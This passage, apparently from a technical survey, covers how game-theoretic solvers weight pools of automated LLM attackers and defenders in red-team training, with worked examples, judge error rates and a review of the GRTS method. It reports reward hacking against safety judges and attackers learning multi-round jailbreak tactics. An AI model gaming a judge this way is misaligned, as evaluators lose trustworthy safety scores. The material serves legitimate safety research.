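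The more important finding for the weights is that judge errors vary with the attack and the model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four models under five attack methods. By their counts, people rated only 1,437 of the responses (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip, and their accuracy depended on the attack, the model and the topic. The sample excluded responses the first judge had passed as safe, so it provides little evidence about easy cases such as plain refusals. But training rewards an attacker for getting responses flagged, so the attacker will tend to produce these hard cases.

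A biased entry can lead the solver to put all the weight on one attack style. Suppose the invented table also had a style D that never draws an unsafe response but often draws garbled ones, and the judge mislabels 30% of D's responses as unsafe, so its measured ASR is 30% against all three defenders. Without D, the equilibrium ASR is 26.7%, so D appears to beat every mixture of the real attacks, and the solver gives it 100% of the weight. The next defender would then train only on attacks that do no harm. If the judge's error rate on D were 25%, D would get no weight. Uniform sampling would give D 25% of the weight in either case, so unlike the solver, it limits the damage from a bad entry.

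Reinforcement learning makes such entries more likely, because a false positive earns an attack the same reward as real harm. Ma and colleagues worry that an attacker trained against a fixed defender will find strings or ciphers that earn reward without representing a real threat. They expect a defender that keeps adapting to reduce the problem, but this wouldn't correct a mistake that the judge makes against every defender. Repeated tries also make false successes more likely, even without training. If the judge mislabels 1% of safe responses as harmful, an attack with 100 tries has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues found that best-of-N, which samples many variations of a prompt, gained disproportionately from false positives.

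The form of the judge's verdict may also matter. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe AdvGame, which trains a separate attacker and defender together. Its judge picks the better of two responses. When they had the judge score each response on its own instead, training rewards looked better, but the trained defender's ASR on HarmBench was 14.1%, compared with 4.7% when the judge compared responses. They take this as a sign of reward hacking, where models learn to raise the score without doing the task better, but they don't claim that comparisons always work better. A payoff table needs a number in each cell, so a judge that compares responses would have to compare each one with a fixed reference answer.

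Gao, and Schwinn and colleagues, suggest multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are unsafe. For style D the precision is zero, so the correction would reduce its ASR to zero. But the precision has to be measured for each pair of attacker and defender, rather than using one figure for the judge. Gao's numbers imply that the HarmBench classifier has a precision of 83.5% and a false-positive rate of about 16%. If those rates carried over to a defender with a true ASR of 5%, the measured ASR would be 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only reduce it to 17%. The correction also doesn't account for unsafe responses that the judge misses.

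Labelling 100 flagged responses in each cell of a 16-by-16 table would take up to 25,600 human labels. Solving the table first and then checking only the few attackers that got most of the weight would take fewer labels, and errors for those attackers would affect the result most. Using a different judge for the table than for training would also help, because the attackers wouldn't have been trained against it.

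### When the payoffs stop being zero-sum

A table of attack success rates stays zero-sum even when the judge is wrong, but a penalty for refusing harmless requests can change that. Suppose defender $j$ refuses a share $h_j$ of a fixed set of harmless requests and loses $\lambda h_j$, while the attacker gains nothing. The attacker's payoff is then $M_{ij}$ and the defender's is $-M_{ij}-\lambda h_j$, so they sum to $-\lambda h_j$ instead of zero.

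The attacker has no influence over $h_j$, so adding $\lambda h_j$ to its payoff does not change which attack is best against any defender. The developer can therefore solve $M_{ij}+\lambda h_j$ as an ordinary zero-sum table and get the same equilibria. The same method works for a variety bonus that depends only on the attacker. It fails when the extra term depends on both the attacker and the defender, for example when the attacker also rewrites the harmless requests to make the defender refuse them.

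AdvGame's attacker does this. It rewords both harmful and harmless requests, and the defender should comply with the harmless ones and answer the harmful ones with a deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. Paulus and colleagues could have made the game zero-sum by rewarding the attacker whenever the defender did badly. They argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy, because it could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. Instead, they swap the defender's two goals, so the attacker wants compliance with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request loses to any that preserves it. In simplified form, with 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, the rewards are:

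| Original request | Defender's response | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Deflects | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | Complies | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless | Deflects | 1 | 0 |
| Either | Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

In this simplified version, the rewards add up to 1 in every row except the last, so the game is close to zero-sum when the defender rarely produces gibberish. A developer can check this by adding both sides' measured payoffs in each cell.

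An invented case shows what goes wrong when gibberish is common. Two attackers write in different languages, and two defenders each understand only one of those languages. All the requests are harmful. In the first language, the defender that understands it complies with 60% of requests and deflects the rest, so the payoffs are 0.6 for the attacker and 0.4 for the defender. In the second, they are 0.4 and 0.6. If the defender doesn't understand the attacker's language, the response is gibberish and both get 0. These payoffs are one-fifth of those in Battle of the Sexes, a standard game that Tuyls and colleagues also use as an example.

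The game has three equilibria. Both sides can settle on the first language, settle on the second, or mix the two, and the attacker's payoff is 0.6, 0.4 or 0.24 depending on which equilibrium the solver returns. The defender also gets 0.24 when both sides mix. If the attacker weights come from the first equilibrium and the defender weights from the second, every response is gibberish. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and attacker weights from one can be paired with defender weights from another. This game also lacks the worst-case guarantee of a zero-sum game, since a defender that settles on the first language gets 0.4 at that equilibrium but 0 if the attacker switches to the second language.

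General-sum equilibria are also harder to compute. Linear programming solves large zero-sum tables quickly, but no known method is fast on every general-sum table. For a pool of 16, this difficulty should matter much less than having to choose between equilibria. The $2\varepsilon$ guarantee still holds for each side, since Tuyls and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the game being zero-sum, but the two sides' gains can add up to $4\varepsilon$.

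Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame itself has a unique equilibrium. Their argument relies on a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which gives each prompt a single best distribution of responses. The argument doesn't apply to a payoff table, where the defending side chooses among a few saved models before it receives any prompt. It also assumes that the ideal defender's response can depend on whether the original request was harmful, but the defender they train receives only the reworded prompt. If an attacker can turn a harmful request and a harmless one into the same prompt, the best response depends on how often each occurs, and therefore on the attacker.

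A developer could still train the models with AdvGame's rewards and set the weights with plain ASR. The table would then be zero-sum, though the defender pool would still need its limit on wrongful refusals. However, the new models would no longer be best responses in the game that the solver solves, so the loop's convergence guarantee would not apply to them.

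## How a solver turns the table into weights

The simplest meta-solver, uniform sampling, does not use the numbers in the table. It gives each of the three attack styles in the invented example a weight of one third. Against that mix, defender a has an ASR of 23.3%, b 30% and c 33.3%. When both sides use uniform weights, exploitability is 16.7 percentage points. The other solvers use the table to reduce exploitability, at least on average.

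### Nash weights by linear programming

In a zero-sum table, the attacking side's Nash weights are the ones with the highest guaranteed ASR, meaning the ASR that remains when the defending side picks its best reply. Call the guaranteed ASR $v$. Finding the weights is a linear program, a problem in which both the goal and the constraints are linear:

$$\max_{p,\,v}\; v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_iM_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every defender } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\qquad p_i\ge 0 .$$

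The example is small enough to solve by hand. Its three constraints, one for each defender, are

$$0.4p_B+0.3p_C\ge v,\qquad 0.6p_A+0.3p_C\ge v,\qquad 0.6p_A+0.4p_B\ge v .$$

If all three hold with equality, subtracting them from each other gives $0.6p_A=0.4p_B=0.3p_C$. The weights are then in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, so they are 2/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 4/9 for C. Each of the three products is 13.3%, and each defender's total is the sum of two of them, so $v$ is 26.7%.

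The defending side solves the mirror image of this program, minimising the highest ASR any attacker can reach. Its weights are 5/9 for a, 3/9 for b and 1/9 for c. Against that mixture, style A succeeds 0.6 × 4/9 of the time, B 0.4 × 6/9 and C 0.3 × 8/9, all equal to 26.7%. The attacking side can guarantee 26.7% and the defending side can prevent anything higher, so the two sides' weights form the equilibrium and exploitability is zero.

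The weakest style gets the most weight. Each style adds its weight times its success rate to the total ASR, and a defender that blocks the style removes that contribution. Under uniform weights, A contributes 20 points, B 13.3 and C 10, so the defending side does best by blocking A. The attacking side can prevent any one style from being the best to block only by making the three contributions equal, so a style that succeeds half as often needs twice the weight. A style's weight therefore reflects how much it is needed to stop a defender from doing well by specialising in blocking another style, not how dangerous it is.

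A new defender therefore can't get below 26.7% ASR by relearning what a, b or c already does. A defender that blocked any two styles would get down to 13.3%. Under uniform weights, that defender would have an ASR between 10% and 20%, depending on which two styles it blocked, and just copying a would get 23.3%.

### Copies of the same attack

Pools of attackers tend to contain near-duplicates, because training runs often converge on the same trick and people write several versions of a style that worked. If the developer adds an exact copy of style A to the pool, uniform sampling gives A half the total weight, and defender a appears to lose only 17.5% of the time. The defender has not changed, and its worst case is still 40%. With ten versions of A in the pool, the defender's average loss rate would be 5.8%.

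Nash weights avoid this. The second copy gives the attacking side no new option, so the total weight on A stays at 2/9, and the solver can split it between the copies in any way. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about ranking game-playing agents. It takes three agents that beat each other in a cycle and adds a duplicate of the third. Averaging over all opponents then makes the second agent look best, because it beats the one that now appears twice. Under Nash weights, the two copies share a third of the weight and all the agents still score equally.

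When a ranking guides training, duplicates can skew the training as well as the ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept submitting whichever model would top a leaderboard. Models and prompts were represented as lists of skills, and some skills were over-represented in the starting prompts. When the leaderboard used Elo ratings, which reward average performance, successive models specialised in the over-represented skills. When it used ratings computed at an equilibrium, the models stayed varied. The simulation used no real language models, but a defender trained on a uniform mix of redundant attackers faces the same incentive to specialise.

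This protection can fail when there are several equilibria. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proves that any mixture of two equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game is also an equilibrium, so choosing the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread weights, gives a unique answer. But entropy counts each copy of a strategy separately. If styles D and E are equally good and any mix of them is optimal, the most even choice gives each half the weight. If a copy of D is added, the same rule gives D and its copy two thirds between them. Liu, Gemp and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for similarity between strategies and treats a group of clones as one.

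### Zero weights and sudden jumps

The rule that weaker styles get more weight holds only up to a point. If C's success rate against defenders a and b falls from 30% to 25%, its Nash weight rises from 44% to 49%, but at 23% its weight is zero. A 40/60 mix of A and B succeeds 24% of the time against both a and b, and 48% against c, so it does better against every defender than a C that never exceeds 23%. At exactly 24%, every weight on C from 0% to 50% is optimal. A linear programming solver may return either end of that range, while the maximum-entropy rule gives C 34%. Even with that rule, C's weight drops abruptly to zero just below 24%, because the only equilibrium there leaves C out.

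A two-point measurement error could therefore determine whether the next defender trains on style C half the time or never. The effect on the guaranteed ASR is much smaller, since leaving C out when its true rate is 25% only lowers it from 24.5% to 24%. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the weights change sharply while the payoffs barely change. In one of their examples, a tiny change in the table moves the solution from an even split between two agents to 100% on one.

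Zero weights are common in solved tables. An attacker gets no weight if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every defender, and strictly better against those the solution uses. It can also get no weight because the solution doesn't use the defenders it would beat. In either case, training would not penalize the next defender for losing its resistance to that attacker. Lanctot and colleagues object to Nash weights because policies trained only on equilibrium opponents may not cope with situations those opponents never create. Balduzzi and colleagues, who favour Nash weights for evaluation, call Nash "a harsh master" and doubt that it is the best way to build a training curriculum.

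One remedy is to soften the solution. In a quantal response equilibrium, each side gives more weight to better moves but never puts everything on the best one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{(Mq)_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(Mq)_k/\tau}},\qquad q_j=\frac{e^{-(M^{\top}p)_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-(M^{\top}p)_k/\tau}} .$$

Here $(Mq)_i$ is attacker $i$'s ASR against the defender mixture and $(M^{\top}p)_j$ is defender $j$'s ASR against the attacker mixture. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights react to differences in ASR. With $\tau$ at 5 percentage points, C gets about 27% of the weight when its ASR is 25% and about 23% when its ASR is 23%, so its weight changes by four points instead of dropping from half to nothing. The guaranteed ASR in the first case drops from 24.5% to about 23%. This solver also loses the protection against duplicates, because every copy adds another term to the sum. Bighashdel and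 colleagues list it among several solvers that researchers have used in PSRO to avoid overfitting to one small table's equilibrium. Another solver on their list mixes the Nash weights with uniform ones, which is simpler and guarantees every attacker some weight.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play reaches the equilibrium by repetition. George Brown proposed it around 1950 as a way to solve zero-sum games by computer. In each round, both sides look at how often the opponent has used each move so far and play the best response to that record. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ count the attackers and defenders used in the first $t$ rounds, the next choices are

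$$i_t\in\arg\max_i\,(My_t)_i,\qquad j_t\in\arg\min_j\,(M^{\top}x_t)_j ,$$

and each side adds one to the count of its choice. The weights are the frequencies $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$. The table below runs the first eight rounds of the example, breaking ties alphabetically.

| Round | Attacker | Defender | Exploitability of the frequencies so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | 40.0 |
| 2 | B | a | 20.0 |
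| 3 | B | a | 20.0 |
| 4 | B | b | 15.0 |
| 5 | B | b | 18.0 |
| 6 | C | b | 15.0 |
| 7 | A | b | 12.9 |
| 8 | A | b | 13.8 |

In round 2, the attacking side has faced only defender a, so it plays B, the best style against a. The defending side has faced only style A, so it stays with a. By round 4, the defending side has faced A once and B twice. Defender a would have had an expected 0.8 failures against that record and b only 0.6, so it switches to b. The attacking side first plays style C in round 6, because C would have done better than A or B against the record of three uses of a and two of b. The defending side first plays c in round 38.

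Exploitability falls unevenly, to 11 points after 10 rounds, 7 after 20 and 3.9 after 100. By then the attacker has used A 34% of the time, B 39% and C 27%. The defender is closer to its equilibrium, with 56%, 36% and 8%. Each side repeats the same move for longer and longer, and from round 54 the attacker plays B for 26 rounds in a row. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out the corresponding pattern for rock-paper-scissors, where the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on without end. Because only the frequencies settle down, the latest move can be a very bad guide to the equilibrium, which is the same weakness as in latest-only training.

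Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The rate implied by her proof is very slow. For $m$ attackers and $n$ defenders, it bounds exploitability after $t$ rounds by a constant times

$$t^{-1/(m+n-2)} .$$

With 16 on each side, the exponent is 1/30, so halving the bound takes about a billion times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, in which case halving it would take only four times as many.

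The conjecture turned out to be false. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found that the rate can be as slow as $t^{-1/n}$ on a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their construction depends on breaking ties in the most harmful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) shows that a fixed tie-breaking order restores Karlin's rate on the same kind of table. Wang then built a 10-by-10 game that has no ties after the first move, but where exploitability still shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that playing one of them undoes the progress in the others.

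*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows that convergence can be slower still. For every whole number $k\ge 2$, it constructs a game in which the rate is $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first move. The game for $k=4$ has 20 moves per side, a plausible size for a pool of attackers, and halving its exploitability takes 16 times as many rounds. These games are carefully engineered, and nothing suggests that tables of measured attack success rates look like them. The rate hardly matters for a table that already exists, since each round takes only a little arithmetic and linear programming gives the exact answer.

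The convergence of fictitious play also depends on the game being zero-sum or of some other favourable type. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in 1964 in which fictitious play never converges to an equilibrium. A developer who adds separate rewards for each side to the table would lose Robinson's guarantee.

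### Why uniform sampling can be more than a default

Fictitious play matters for red-team training mainly because of its link to uniform sampling. Suppose the pools start with one attacker and one defender, and every pass of the PSRO loop uses uniform weights. If training finds exact best responses, each pass is one round of fictitious play in the full game. The pool is the record of past moves, so sampling its members uniformly reproduces the frequencies $x_t/t$ and $y_t/t$.

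Uniform sampling over such a pool is therefore a solver that provably converges, at least for a finite zero-sum game. In the example, the attacker pool would contain 34 copies of A, 39 of B and 27 of C after 100 rounds. Duplicates can do damage, but here they are useful because a style that is repeatedly the best response keeps getting added, which increases its share of the pool. If the developer deleted the duplicates, uniform sampling would go back to a third for each style and exploitability would return to 16.7 points.

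The argument fails for a pool assembled in another way. If a pool has ten handwritten versions of a role-play attack, or many entries in one category because one person enjoyed writing them, the repetition has no strategic basis. The argument also fails if the developer trains members against something other than the uniform mix, or keeps only those that pass a novelty test. In these cases, uniform sampling just averages over whatever is in the pool.

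Even in a suitable pool, fictitious play takes a lot of compute when every round is a training run. It took 100 rounds to bring the example down to 3.9 points, while the double oracle loop with Nash weights reached zero with three members on each side. Lanctot and colleagues explain that fictitious play can sharpen its weights only by generating the same best responses again. A solver that works from the table can change the weights without training anything. But a real project may be able to run only five or ten passes. With so few, convergence theorems are of little use in predicting how either method will do, and much depends on the first few responses.

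### Replicator dynamics

Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology. The weights are the shares of different types in a population, and a type grows if it does better than the population's average. For the two sides of the payoff table,

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\big[(Mq)_i-p^{\top}Mq\big],\qquad \frac{dq_j}{dt}=q_j\big[p^{\top}Mq-(M^{\top}p)_j\big].$$

The example starts with uniform weights, which give an average ASR of 28.9%. Style A succeeds 40% of the time, 11.1 points above average, so its weight grows at that rate. The weights of B and C shrink because they succeed only 26.7% and 20% of the time. Among the defenders, a does better than average, so its weight grows too. As defender a becomes more common, A's success rate falls below average and B and C recover, which favours the other defenders.

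The process never settles. To see why, measure the distance from the current weights to the equilibrium $(p^*,q^*)$ by relative entropy:

$$D=\sum_i p_i^*\ln\frac{p_i^*}{p_i}+\sum_j q_j^*\ln\frac{q_j^*}{q_j}.$$

Substituting the growth rates gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=p^{\top}Mq^*-p^{*\top}Mq .$$

In the example's equilibrium, every attacker and every defender has positive weight. Against $q^*$, every attacker has an ASR of 26.7%, so the first term is 26.7% whatever $p$ is. Against $p^*$, every defender also has an ASR of 26.7%, so the second term is 26.7% too. The distance therefore stays at about 0.20, its value at the uniform starting point, and the weights keep circling the equilibrium without getting closer, though their path need not repeat exactly.

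Their average over time does converge. Dividing the first equation by $p_i$ and averaging from time 0 to $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p_i(T)}{p_i(0)}=(M\bar q)_i-\bar V ,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the defender weights and $\bar V$ the average ASR over the same period. A weight that starts at 1/3 can at most triple, so no attacker's ASR against $\bar q$ is more than $(\ln 3)/T$ above $\bar V$. The same argument for the defending side shows that no defender's ASR against the averaged attackers is more than $(\ln 3)/T$ below it. The exploitability of the averages is then at most $2(\ln 3)/T$, or 2.2 percentage points at $T=100$. For larger pools, the logarithm grows only slowly. A developer who uses replicator dynamics should take the averaged weights, since the final ones depend on where in the circle the run happened to stop.

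This smooth 1/T rate holds in continuous time. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits Harris with establishing the same rate in 1998 for a continuous version of fictitious play. A computer has to take steps of some size $\delta$, and each step overshoots slightly, so in the example the weights spiral outwards. If nothing stops them, some attackers will spend long periods with almost no weight.

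Lanctot and colleagues' projected replicator dynamics puts a floor under every weight. After each step, it moves the weights to the nearest point at which every member of a pool of $n$ has at least $\gamma/n$:

$$p\leftarrow P\!\left(p+\delta\,\frac{dp}{dt}\right),\qquad p_i\ge\frac{\gamma}{n}.$$

With three attackers and $\gamma=0.3$, the floor is 10%. If a step produced weights of 5%, 35% and 60%, the projection would raise the first to 10% and subtract 2.5 percentage points from each of the others, leaving 32.5% and 57.5%.

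A floor, or minimum weight, can keep a weak attacker in use with little loss in guaranteed ASR. When style C succeeds only 23% of the time, its Nash weight is zero and the guaranteed ASR is 24%. Giving C 10% and splitting the rest 40/60 between A and B lowers the guarantee only to 23.9%, and one in ten attempts against the next defender still uses style C. The loss is larger for an attacker that is useless, or one whose successes are all mistakes by the judge. A floor on each entry also favours duplicates, because ten copies of a style get ten times the minimum.

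The survey by Bighashdel and colleagues also describes a version that stops early, once neither side could gain more than a set amount by switching to another pool member. In the example, the current weights keep a fixed distance from the equilibrium, so a solver that takes very small steps and doesn't average the weights would never meet a strict enough threshold.

### Multiplicative weights and regret matching

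Multiplicative weights, which Lanctot and colleagues use under the name Hedge, multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the member's payoff:

$$p_i\leftarrow\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta\,(Mq)_i}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\eta\,(Mq)_k}} .$$

Starting from uniform weights, one update with a step size $\eta$ of 5 changes the attackers' weights to 53%, 27% and 20%. With very small steps, the rule becomes the replicator equation, since each weight's logarithm changes by $\eta$ times its payoff, minus a term that all the weights share. With very large steps, nearly all the weight goes to the attacker with the highest total payoff so far, much as in fictitious play. Some smoothing of the best response makes the process more reliable. Daskalakis and Pan point out that a variant of fictitious play that adds random noise to the totals before choosing is known to achieve the $t^{-1/2}$ rate that Karlin conjectured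 for the original.

Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each attacker would have done than the mixture actually used:

$$R_i\leftarrow R_i+(Mq)_i-p^{\top}Mq ,$$

and sets the new weights in proportion to the positive totals. If there are none, it uses uniform weights. In the example's first update, only A and a have positive totals, so each gets 100%. Then A fails against a, where B would have succeeded 40% of the time and C 30%. The totals become 11.1, 37.8 and 21.1 points, and the attacker weights 16%, 54% and 30%. In a zero-sum table the average of the weights over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. No step size has to be chosen, which may be one reason the method is popular.

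Uniform weighting was also the starting point for SHOR-PSRO, a solver that a language model helped to find. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, gave the program for uniform PSRO weights to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the program, and AlphaEvolve favoured versions that left lower exploitability on four small games. A version could use one rule to set training weights and another to choose the final mixture. SHOR-PSRO combines a form of regret matching with a smoothed version of the single best strategy, and shifts between the two on a schedule.

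Li and colleagues then removed parts to see which ones mattered. Without the regret matching, exploitability on the games held out from the search rose by a factor of about 18.5. Removing the blending or the schedule slightly improved the held-out results, so those parts were probably overfitted to the four games. From what remained they built a simpler solver, PM-PSRO. It replaces the regret with each member's payoff minus the plain average over the pool,

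$$g_i=(Mq)_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_k (Mq)_k ,$$

then applies regret matching to $g$ and averages the weights over all steps. It also runs for more steps as the pool grows. Exploitability on held-out games was about 13% lower than with SHOR-PSRO. Both solvers ranked in the top three on all 18 games when compared with five standard ones, including uniform weights and projected replicator dynamics, and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

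It is hard to say whether this carries over to red-team training. The experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, neither of which is available for language models. The reported solvers come from one run of the evolutionary search, and PM-PSRO has no convergence proof. PM-PSRO's plain average also counts each copy of an attacker separately, so duplicates can change its updates in a way that they don't change the Nash solution. A developer could test this by adding a copy of a known attacker and solving the table again.

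### α-Rank and sampling by success rate

α-Rank also imagines an evolving population, but one in which nearly everybody on a side uses the same strategy at any time. Occasionally a mutant appears with a different strategy, and it is more likely to take over if it earns a higher payoff. The share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the long run becomes its weight. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that researchers adopted it for games with many players or without the zero-sum property, where Nash equilibria are hard to compute and there may be several. α-Rank gives a single answer. A two-sided table of success rates has neither problem, so there is less reason to use it here, and its weights don't come with the Nash guarantee about the worst case.

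Sampling by success rate is simpler than any of these methods and needs only one column of the table. The developer measures the current defender's ASR against each saved attacker, written $r_i$, and samples attackers in proportion to a power of it:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,k}} .$$

A larger $k$ concentrates training on the attackers that the defender handles worst. Weighting by $r_i(1-r_i)$ instead favours attackers that succeed about half the time. DeepMind used rules like these, based on win rates, to choose many of the training opponents for its StarCraft program AlphaStar. Measuring the win rates can take almost no extra compute, because training already produces scored attempts.

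Suppose the current defender is a. The three styles succeed against it 0%, 40% and 30% of the time, so with $k=1$ their weights are 0%, 57% and 43%. This targets the defender's weaknesses, but it drops style A, which the defender has only just learned to block and may forget how to resist as training continues. If the developer keeps measuring A, its success rate will then rise and the rule will give it weight again. The defender's resistance therefore depends on how quickly the measurements detect that rise, and an attacker with zero weight produces no new attempts to measure. A minimum weight for each attacker, like the floor in projected replicator dynamics, solves this.

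Weighting styles in proportion to their success rates can also favor the styles that Nash weights disfavor. Against a uniform mix of the three defenders, the styles succeed 40%, 26.7% and 20% of the time, so the rule gives A 46%, B 31% and C 23%. Defender a would have an ASR of only 19.2% on this mix, compared with 23.3% under uniform sampling, so a developer who chose the next defender by its average result would have even more reason to choose another copy of a. The rule works better with success rates against the model in training, because the weights can then change with that model's mistakes. Like uniform sampling, it gives an attacker with ten copies ten shares of the weight.

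## The Gamified Red-teaming Solver

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Game*, applied the PSRO loop to language models and called their method the Gamified Red-teaming Solver (GRTS). Their 2024 revision, renamed *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, compares GRTS with a simpler training method and includes an appendix on the problems they ran into. Their models were small even for the time, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because anyone who weights attackers by solving a game has to choose a judge, a solver and a way to tell whether the loop worked.

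### The loop on small models

Both sides start from StableLM, a 3-billion-parameter chat model from Stability AI. In the revised version, the first defender is StableLM unchanged, and the first attacker is a copy that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on adversarial conversations. Each dialogue has three rounds. The opening prompt comes from a dataset, which varies the starting point, and the attacker writes the prompts for the other two rounds. Messages are only 30 to 50 tokens long.

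The judge is another StableLM with a scoring layer, which Ma and colleagues trained on 300,000 examples of human safety preferences. It gives each response a toxicity score, above zero for harmful and below zero for harmless. The game's payoffs are these scores rather than success rates. The attacker tries to raise the score and the defender tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

GRTS trains its best responses with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. Each training run uses about 20,000 dialogues. Every new attacker starts from the first attacker, and every new defender starts from the original StableLM.

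Restarting keeps a new attacker from inheriting an old one's narrow habits but also discards what the old one learned. The fifteenth attacker gets the same 20,000 dialogues as the first, so any lasting improvement has to come from better opponents.

For the game-solving part, Ma and colleagues ported the PSRO code from OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning algorithms. Their descriptions leave open which weights the training used. The 2023 version mentions both Nash and uniform solvers, and its pseudocode starts with uniform weights and then computes new ones from the payoff table by an unspecified rule. The revised appendix gives the objective for a new model $\pi$ as

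$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\text{Population}}\big[R(\pi,\pi')\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is an opponent from the pool and $R$ is the reward. The formula has no weights in it, and the same appendix uses uniform weights to compute exploitability. If the training also drew its opponents uniformly, GRTS was closer to fictitious play than to a loop with Nash weights.

### What the extra rounds added

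The attackers made use of having several rounds of conversation. When Ma and colleagues held the defender fixed and trained only the attacker, its success rate late in training was highest in the third round. Attackers also learned to change topics between rounds, and were more likely to do so when attacks on the current topic rarely worked, apparently looking for an easier one. A test with one prompt per dialogue would miss this tactic.

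The defender's learning curve is harder to interpret. In the 2023 version, its reward levelled off after about 6,000 prompts in the second and third rounds, but only after about 16,000 in the first round, where the prompts came from the dataset. Ma and colleagues conclude that the defender can handle both human-written prompts and automated attackers. But the defender would also learn faster from the attacker's prompts if they were less varied than the dataset's, a narrowing that a pool of attackers should prevent. After training step 600, the success rates in the second and third rounds rose again, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the attacker finding new weaknesses.

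The revision varies the number of rounds per dialogue from one to five while holding the total number of rounds constant, so a run has 60,000 one-round dialogues or 12,000 five-round ones. This control is sensible because longer dialogues would otherwise also mean more training.

### The diversity bonus

GRTS rewards a new attacker for being unlike the ones already in the pool. If $\Pi$ is the attacker pool and $q$ the weights on the defenders, the new attacker is

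$$\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\,U(\pi,q)+\tau\,D(\Pi\cup\{\pi\})\Big],\qquad D(\Pi)=\sum_k f(\lambda_k).$$

Here $U$ is the attacker's payoff and $\tau$ sets how heavily diversity is weighted relative to that payoff. GRTS computes $D$ by representing the meaning of each attacker's past output as a vector. The similarities between these vectors form a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, which measure how many distinct directions the pool covers and how strongly it covers each one.

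For example, if two attackers have vectors of length 1 and similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $1+s$ and $1-s$. Unrelated attackers give 1 and 1, while identical ones give 2 and 0. The eigenvalues add up to 2 in both cases, so the reward for diversity must come entirely from the shape of $f$.

| Choice of $f(x)$ | Bonus for two unrelated attackers | Bonus for two identical attackers |
|---|---|---|
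| $1-e^{-x}$ | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| $x$ | 2 | 2 |
| $e^{x}$ | 5.44 | 8.39 |

The first function rewards variety, the second is neutral and the third rewards copies. All three satisfy the definition in the 2023 version, which requires a power series with a positive slope. The accompanying proposition also assumes that $f$ is concave, meaning its slope falls as $x$ grows, which rules out the third. Confusingly, the text calls $f$ convex just before the proposition calls it concave. A developer who reuses the formula should choose a concave function, like the first one in the table.

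Some evidence suggests that the attackers in the pool differed from each other. For the revision, Ma and colleagues sorted the output of five attackers by topic with OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that classifies harmful text. The two rows labelled "hate" add up to 4% of one attacker's output and 52% of another's, and violence ranges from 1% to 26%. Separate training runs can also produce different attackers by chance, so these shares don't show how much of the variety came from the bonus.

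The other diversity results are weaker. In the 2023 version, the attackers' semantic diversity fell somewhat as the loop went on. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the context that each dialogue imposes, and report that topics and methods varied more between rounds. The revision also measures diversity by comparing short word sequences, but the routine as printed averages the cosine similarity between pairs of sentences, which is higher when the sentences are more alike. Unless the code subtracts the result from 1, a higher "diversity" score means less variety.

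The revision also plots the attack prompts in five clusters. The clustering algorithm, K-means, returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so it would divide even a narrow set of prompts into five.

### What the exploitability curve measures

The main result in the 2023 version is that exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that GRTS found an approximate Nash equilibrium, but whether it did depends on how they computed exploitability.

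According to the revised appendix, GRTS plays the saved attackers against the saved defenders, fills in the payoff table, gives every pool member the same weight and computes exploitability. If it had used exact equilibrium weights and let each side switch only to other pool members, exploitability would have been zero at every iteration. Exploitability can therefore be above zero only if the weights are not an equilibrium of the table or some opponents come from outside it.

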